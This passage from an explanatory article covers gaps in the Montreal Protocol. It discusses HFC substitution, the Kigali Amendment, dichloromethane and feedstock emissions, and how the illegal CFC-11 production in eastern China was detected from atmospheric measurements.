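HCFCs were the first widely used replacements for CFCs in refrigeration. They still deplete the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do, so the parties added them to the list too. Developed countries finished phasing them out in 2020, and developing countries have until 2030, with small allowances for servicing old equipment.

Companies then turned to HFCs, which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Eel farmers made a similar switch to an unlisted species, but the switch to HFCs solved the problem the treaty was written for and worsened global warming. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the Kigali Amendment, which phases HFCs down, will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

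Like the original treaty, the Kigali Amendment on HFCs bans trade with countries outside it. Its limits needed 20 ratifications to take effect, but its trade bans need 70 and do not begin until 2033. Most countries have already ratified it. Barrett and his co-authors think the trade measure makes ratification in every country's interest, and they point to strong bipartisan support in the US Senate. Since the bans are still years away, countries must have ratified in anticipation of them or for other reasons, such as money from the treaty's fund or American companies' wish to sell the replacements. World production of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

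### What the list still leaves out

The Montreal Protocol has never restricted some chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including dichloromethane, an industrial solvent that breaks down within months. *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations* found that Chinese emissions grew from 231,000 tonnes in 2011 to 628,000 in 2019, an increase about as large as the whole world's. The study also estimated that if global emissions stayed at their 2019 level, the Antarctic ozone layer would recover about five years later than it would with no dichloromethane emissions. The increase may not be leakage, because factories use dichloromethane for many purposes and the study measured the gas in the air without showing that it had replaced anything the treaty restricts.

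The treaty also exempts listed chemicals that factories use as feedstock, the raw material for making other substances. The parties wrote this exemption assuming that only 0.5% would escape and that use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, found that the typical figure is now 3.6%. Use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

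The two errors multiply. Under the original assumption, 100 tonnes of feedstock in 2000 would have released half a tonne. For every 100 tonnes in 2000, there were 263 in 2024, and 3.6% of that is about 9.5 tonnes, 19 times as much. Reimann and colleagues estimate that emissions at this rate could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by seven years (range six to 11).

Exemptions for particular uses are also hard to police, because the same chemical can be legal for one use and illegal for another. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* used about 12,000 air samples to estimate that the region was still releasing 7,600 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year, more than a decade after the phase-out of non-exempt uses. Some of this may have escaped from permitted processes, but the measurements alone cannot distinguish leaks at legal factories from emissions at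 illegal ones.

### CFC-11 from inside a member country

By 2010, members were supposed to have stopped making CFC-11 except for exempt uses. Old foam and equipment would still leak the gas, but less each year, so its concentration in the air should have fallen faster and faster. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that the decline slowed by about half after 2012.

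They estimated from the concentrations that emissions averaged 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 from 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006. More detailed simulations showed that changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere might explain as much as half of the apparent increase.

Other measurements also pointed to new production. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by 50%, as it would if emissions in the north had increased. Air reaching an observatory in Hawaii from eastern Asia carried extra CFC-11 together with other industrial gases, a pattern not seen before 2013. Old foam was an unlikely source, because it would have had to release its gas twice as fast as it did 15 years earlier.

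Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, which are close enough to trace the gas to a region. They estimated that eastern China emitted 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000. This increase, most of which came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, is a little over half of the global increase that Montzka and colleagues calculated. The source of the rest is unknown, but NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)* suggests that it lay in parts of the world that the monitoring stations do not cover.

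Air samples could not identify the industry responsible. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had gone to China in 2018 and reported widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by makers of insulating foam, mostly in the same area (*New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*). Chinese authorities also found and closed some illegal production sites.

Global CFC-11 emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000, and eastern China's fell below their 2008–2012 average. CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, called the episode the treaty's first known substantive violation, and quoted Montzka as saying that the treaty "appears to have passed" a major test. Publicity and enforcement probably contributed to the decline. But eastern China's emissions of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 had started to fall a year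 or two earlier, so some producers may have stopped before the first study appeared in May 2018.

The bans on trade with non-members could not have prevented this, because China had been a member since 1991. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4A* does restrict trade by a member that cannot stop producing a chemical despite its best efforts, but it only bans that member from exporting used or recycled supplies. The treaty also has a procedure for members that break the rules, but somebody has to detect the violation first. In this case, detection took about five years and depended on scientists being able to measure the gas from another country.

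Because of the illegal production, foam and equipment in eastern China may hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013. If 3.2% of that escapes each year, a rate that Montzka and colleagues use for older stocks, about 3,600 tonnes will escape in the first year, and the leak will continue for decades.
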